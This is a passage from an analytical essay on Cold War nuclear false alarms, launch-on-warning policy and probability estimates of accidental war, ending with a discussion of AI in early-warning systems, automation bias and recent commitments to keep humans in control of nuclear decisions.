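The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a member of the National Security Council staff who later directed the CIA. By Brzezinski's account to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

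Sources disagree about the date of the call. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Kimball dated the call to 3 June 1980, but an almost identical article published by the news agency IPS, *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), places it in the November alarm.

The records fit June better than November. The false reports in June began at 2.25 a.m. and continued for half an hour, long enough for three calls, while the November alarm lasted only six to eight minutes. In June, SAC's screen showed 200 SLBMs and 2,020 ICBMs in succession, which is close to Gates's 250 and 2,200. The November alarm showed 1,400 missiles. Odom also told Brzezinski that he had monitored the June conference and found it "eerie". But the official chronologies of 3 June do not mention a call to Brzezinski, and NORAD had reported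 within minutes that there was no attack, so the story of a last-minute rescue may be exaggerated.

Gates or Brzezinski may have merged two or even three incidents. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang Odom about a falling rocket body that had appeared on radar as a missile fired from off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

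### The Senate's findings and the repairs

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June failures had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The electronics had produced false information and people had correctly rejected it, so in that sense "the total system worked properly". They also defended SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting the engines does not commit them to a mission. But the "air of confusion" that followed worried them, and they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come just before it.

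The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was harsher, later saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible if a premature reaction includes sending up bombers and command aircraft, since either could have alarmed the Soviet Union without any missile being fired.

NORAD's computer system was based on plans made in 1968 but came into use only in 1979, and there was disagreement about why it was so poor. Hart and Goldwater blamed purchasing rules that treated missile-warning computers like payroll computers, and wanted an exemption. GAO's auditors, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), instead blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable machines. They also told Congress that the purchasing law had nothing to do with the problem.

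The repairs dealt with most of the weaknesses that June had exposed:

- NORAD changed the filler message so that it reported only the state of the line, and added parity and cyclic redundancy checks.
- A new display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded if an attack message went out.
- SAC's duty officer now had, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.
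- A permanently open telephone line let the command posts compare what they saw.
- NORAD finally got a separate site for testing, which opened in September 1980.

The GAO put the cost of the repairs at more than $16 million, and in 1985 it found that the false reports had not stopped. Hart and Goldwater had expected this and wrote that the country would have to rely on the people running the system to recognise the next false report.

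### What the operators had to go on

Brown took the same view. In a Defense Department memo of 13 June 1980, he accepted that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading information and said that "human safeguards" were there for that reason. In both November and June, people rejected the computers' false reports after checking them against the satellites and radars, which were reporting correctly throughout. SAC and the Pentagon received data on submarine missiles directly from the sensors, so they could check NORAD's figures. An officer with only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt the attack it showed in November, because it looked just like a real one.

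Checking a warning also takes time. If ICBMs are on the way, a six-minute check still leaves time for a decision, but against missiles from submarines close to the coast it could use up most or all of the decision time. The November display showed more than 200 SLBMs. After the June alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to back a command system that could survive a large attack and let the president respond later, instead of "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

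## Does the evidence support Barnaby's argument?

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that a single technical fault was very unlikely to start a nuclear war. He thought designers could guard against an isolated event such as a failed chip, since each new layer of sensors brought new checks. He believed this kind of danger had fallen over the previous 25 years because the warning systems had become more complex.

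Barnaby worried about several things going wrong at once during a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, with Britain and France attacking Egypt and an uprising under way in Hungary, the Americans received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the hundred fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Together, though, the reports looked like the start of a war, and General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's plan for all-out nuclear strikes.

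Bracken wrote that by the 1980s each side had tied its sensors so closely to its weapons, and watched the other so closely, that the two forces were in some respects a single system. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles came unusually near the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft, and the submarines soon withdrew. If both forces had already been on alert, each precaution might have looked like preparation for an attack and led to another, as the mobilisations of 1914 did. Leaders could then believe that their only choice was whether to strike first or second.

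Some of Bracken's evidence is shaky. He wrote that American missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher alert in November 1979, which contradicts the defense secretary's secret report to President Carter. The journalist Daniel Ford thought the command system much less reliable than Bracken did. According to a review of both men's work in The New York Review of Books, a general showing Ford round NORAD picked up the direct line to the White House and found nobody at the other end. But this incident is better evidence that the United States might fail to retaliate than that it might launch by mistake.

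Bracken's objection weakens the claim that computer errors make war increasingly likely. He agreed that computers and people make mistakes, but he thought the system caught isolated ones, so more computers need not mean more danger. He did not undermine the earlier steps of the reconstructed argument, because his own account of a crisis depends on the advantage of striking first and on leaders having very little time. His objection also does not affect Barnaby's own 1981 argument, which did not depend on accidents.

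### How likely was a fatal false alarm?

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that under launch-on-warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They took their false-alarm data from NORAD. Their mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence suggested that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch-on-warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers expected to have to adopt it in a serious crisis. Their concerns about missiles with short flight times and the growing automation of warning systems are closer to the reconstructed argument than Barnaby's own 1981 Introduction is.

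The result depends heavily on what counts as a serious alarm. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey. They had counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation followed automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh objected that this ignored the people in the system. She also thought conferences had become more frequent for harmless reasons: NORAD had more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the rules for calling them.

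The assumption can reasonably be defended, at least for a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, also treated an unresolved low-level conference as a serious alarm when tension was high. They explained that a positive report from one sensor system would then be enough for a high-confidence warning, and that losing a sensor to a presumed attack would count as a positive report. In a crisis, officers could therefore take much longer to rule out an alarm that they would dismiss on an ordinary day.

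A simple formula, separate from the 1986 model, shows what these choices do to the answer:

P = 1 − exp(−λpT)

Here λ is the number of serious alarms a year, p is the share that officers fail to resolve in time, and T is the length of the crisis in years. If alarms arrive at random, λpT is the average number of unresolved alarms during the crisis, and exp(−λpT) is the chance that there are none. For a three-month crisis, T is 0.25. Based on NORAD's counts for 1979 and early 1980, λ would be about 98 if every display conference about a possible threat counts as a serious alarm, and about 2.7 if only the Threat Assessment Conferences do.

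| Share not resolved in time (p) | Risk with 98 alarms a year | Risk with 2.7 alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 91% | 6% |
| 100% | almost 100% | 49% |

Wallace and colleagues found an even chance, which would require officers to fail on about 3 per cent of alarms by the broad count, or on nearly all of them by the narrow count.

The historical record sets some limit on p. Between 1977 and 1984 about a thousand indications needed a second look, and none led to a launch. A thousand successes in a row are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which on the broad count would mean a 7 per cent risk in three months. But this record comes from peacetime, when no government had bound itself to launch if a warning stayed unresolved. It is also unclear whether to count the alarm of 3 June 1980 as a success. NORAD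 reported after three minutes that the sensors had detected nothing, but the conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning, by which time submarine missiles would have landed in a real attack.

Nobody knows how much higher p would be in a crisis, so the 50 per cent figure depends mostly on assumptions. The evidence that launch policy matters is stronger. Despite her criticism, Marsh concluded that accidental war was not very probable under "launch under attack", which she treated as a separate policy, but significantly more likely under launch-on-warning.

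### The case for launching early, and its critics in government

Supporters of launch-on-warning thought it made war less likely, because a first strike would hit only empty silos. Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, commented in 1970 that the option would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, said it gave the president an alternative to riding out the attack and retaliating with whatever was left. This is a serious reply to Barnaby's worry about first strikes. If accurate missiles reward the side that fires first, the ability to launch early takes away much of the reward.

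Supporters of launch-on-warning relied on independent sensors and a presidential decision to prevent accidents. The McDonnell Douglas analysts of 1971 called the chance of two different warning systems reporting the same false attack "infinitesimal". The arithmetic supports them if the errors are independent. If each of two sensors has a 1 per cent chance of a false report in a given period, both will give one in an average of 1 in 10,000 periods. But if either sensor alone can confirm an attack, as a crisis rule might allow, the chance of a false confirmation rises to about 2 per cent, some 200 times higher. Independent sensors also do not prevent faults in the equipment that handles their reports, such as NORAD's computers.

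Several officials who knew the system well were unconvinced by launch-on-warning. A 1969 briefing paper for Henry Kissinger reported that half the initial warnings from one type of long-range radar were false, although a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Paul Nitze, a hawkish member of the US arms-control delegation, thought launch-on-warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but accepted that vulnerable missiles might force the country into it. In the autumn of 1979, a few weeks before the November false alarm, William Odom urged Zbigniew Brzezinski to get the new option removed from the war plan. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" and that many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Explosions from this first wave could also destroy American warheads that arrived later.

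The Pentagon's 1978 study described a problem that better sensors could not solve. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass within minutes to a surviving successor who had been briefed and understood how the system assessed attacks.

These critics did not oppose nuclear deterrence, which makes their doubts more persuasive. But they object mostly to using the option, and much of its deterrent value comes from having it. In 1975 RAND's analysts tried to separate having the option from using it. They wanted the United States to be able to launch its missiles before they were destroyed, so that no enemy could count on destroying them in their silos, but they did not think saving the ICBMs justified "such an awesome commitment". Presidents have kept the capability ever since. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller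 role for launch under attack (American officials' term for launch before impact), but neither changed the posture in office.

### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 a newly installed Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a few missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust. According to Kimball, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said he had defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. He reasoned that nobody starts a war "with only five missiles".

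This was another isolated fault that a person caught, as Bracken would have expected, but with a smaller margin of safety than at NORAD. The American officers had procedures for checking a warning against other sensors, whereas Petrov went against his procedures. His reasoning would not have helped with the display of November 1979, which showed more than a thousand missiles. It could also have misled him if the Americans had begun a real attack with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

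The Russian alarm of 25 January 1995 involved no known malfunction. Radars detected a real object, a large research rocket launched off the coast of Norway, and its flight resembled the opening of an American attack. Russia did not release official details, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that President Boris Yeltsin took part directly in assessing the warning and deciding not to retaliate. Yeltsin said the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system.

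Russian experts answered Western criticism by saying that the 1995 alarm proved their system worked. The system did produce the right decision, but the alarm also put the question of nuclear retaliation to a head of state when Russia and the United States were not in a crisis. No NORAD alarm is known to have gone that far. Neither the 1983 nor the 1995 alarm tests Bracken's main fear, because neither involved two alerted forces reacting to each other. Both do weaken the case for his confidence in layers of checks, since the check that mattered in 1983 was one officer's opinion about how wars begin.

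### Can computers give leaders more time?

Better computers might have recognised a research rocket sooner and spared Yeltsin his decision. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for Barnaby's old institute, SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could process sensor data much faster and potentially give decision-makers more time to respond.

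How much decision time faster computers could add depends on what is causing the delay. In the ICBM timetable from around 1980, radar confirmation at minute 15 left eight minutes for a launch order. Radar cannot detect missiles until they come within range, however fast the computers are. If an AI system could confirm the attack from satellite data alone by minute three, the president would have up to 20 minutes instead of eight, but only by giving up confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Slow computers were not the problem in June 1980 either, since most of the delay came after NORAD had its answer.

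Better discrimination between real and false signals is more promising. Marsh pointed out that, with any given equipment, commanders can reduce the risk of failing to answer a real attack only by accepting a greater risk of answering a false one. Better equipment can reduce both risks, but real attacks are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Suppose there were 2,500 ambiguous events a year, roughly the rate of routine conferences in 1979–80, and one real attack a century. A system that never missed an attack and wrongly flagged one ambiguous event in a thousand would produce 2.5 false alarms a year, and only 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be real. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, the figure would rise to only 4 per cent. Its operators would then see a false alarm just once every four years, however, and they might stop expecting one.

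Su and colleagues note that there have also been too few nuclear crises to provide the data needed to train such a system with machine learning. Simulated attacks could supply some of the missing data, but the most convincing false alarm in NORAD's history was a simulated attack mistaken for a real one.

Armed forces do not always use better technology to reduce false alarms. The Nautilus Institute (2026) summarised a warning instruction from US Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear forces. For regional warning, the instruction allows some possible false warnings in order to give more time to alert forces.

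### AI and launch postures today

The most direct modern support for Barnaby comes from Su and colleagues, who argue that AI-assisted tracking could threaten mobile launchers and missile submarines, and that a government afraid of losing them might adopt launch-on-warning. This supplies the step Barnaby left out in 1981, between the temptation to strike first and the loss of decision time. The argument is still largely a forecast. Su and colleagues found no direct link yet between AI and current efforts to make launch-on-warning workable, though many nuclear-armed states have explored using AI in early warning. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more exposed.

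The United States and Russia still keep forces that can launch within minutes. American officials tend to call this posture "launch under attack", a term that Su and colleagues consider misleading. China is harder to classify. Chernavskikh and Palayer list it among the states that typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, but the US government has claimed that China may be moving to launch-on-warning. In 2020 a retired Chinese missile-force officer also said that his country could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in 2016 that a Chinese move to launch-on-warning would increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

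India and Pakistan are so close together that their leaders have hardly any time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. During the fighting of May 2025, India launched BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for commanders to confer. Su and colleagues see the episode as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response, even though a wrong decision by an automated system could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

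### Is a human decision enough?

Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep people in charge. France, Britain and the United States did so in a joint 2022 paper. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Pakistan endorsed an international document with a similar commitment that year. That makes five of the nine nuclear-armed states. Russian experts broadly favour the principle, but Russia has the "Dead Hand", which RAND describes as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders.

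The latest commitment is broader and vaguer. On 20 November 2026, a day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that a human should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Xi had publicly called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

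A person can take part in assessing a warning and still add very little. The officers who rejected the NORAD alarms had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computers, and Petrov had his own idea of what an attack would look like. Their judgement was useful because they had something to check the computer's output against. An officer whose only information is an AI system's combined assessment of every sensor does not. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore worry less that AI will remove people altogether than that it will undermine the conditions people need to use their judgement. They point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it, which gets worse when people are short of time or cannot see how the machine reached its answer.

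Even without AI, a president would have little basis for certainty before launching on warning. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department thought it possible that "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress without confirmation that warheads had exploded. Launch-on-warning requires the president to decide before that confirmation exists. An AI system could make a president feel more certain, but that certainty would be justified only if the system were reliable in a situation that has never occurred. If leaders approved whatever the machine reported, p in the earlier formula would be close to 100 per cent. Even at 2.7 serious alarms a year, the chance of a mistaken launch in a three-month crisis would then be nearly one in two.

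Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest training operators to challenge AI recommendations, checking information across several systems, and requiring more than one person's authorisation before nuclear weapons are used. Requiring joint authorisation would be a large change for the United States, Russia and France, where one leader can order a strike alone. All three measures also take time, so a president with eight minutes to decide could use them only if willing to miss the deadline for launching.
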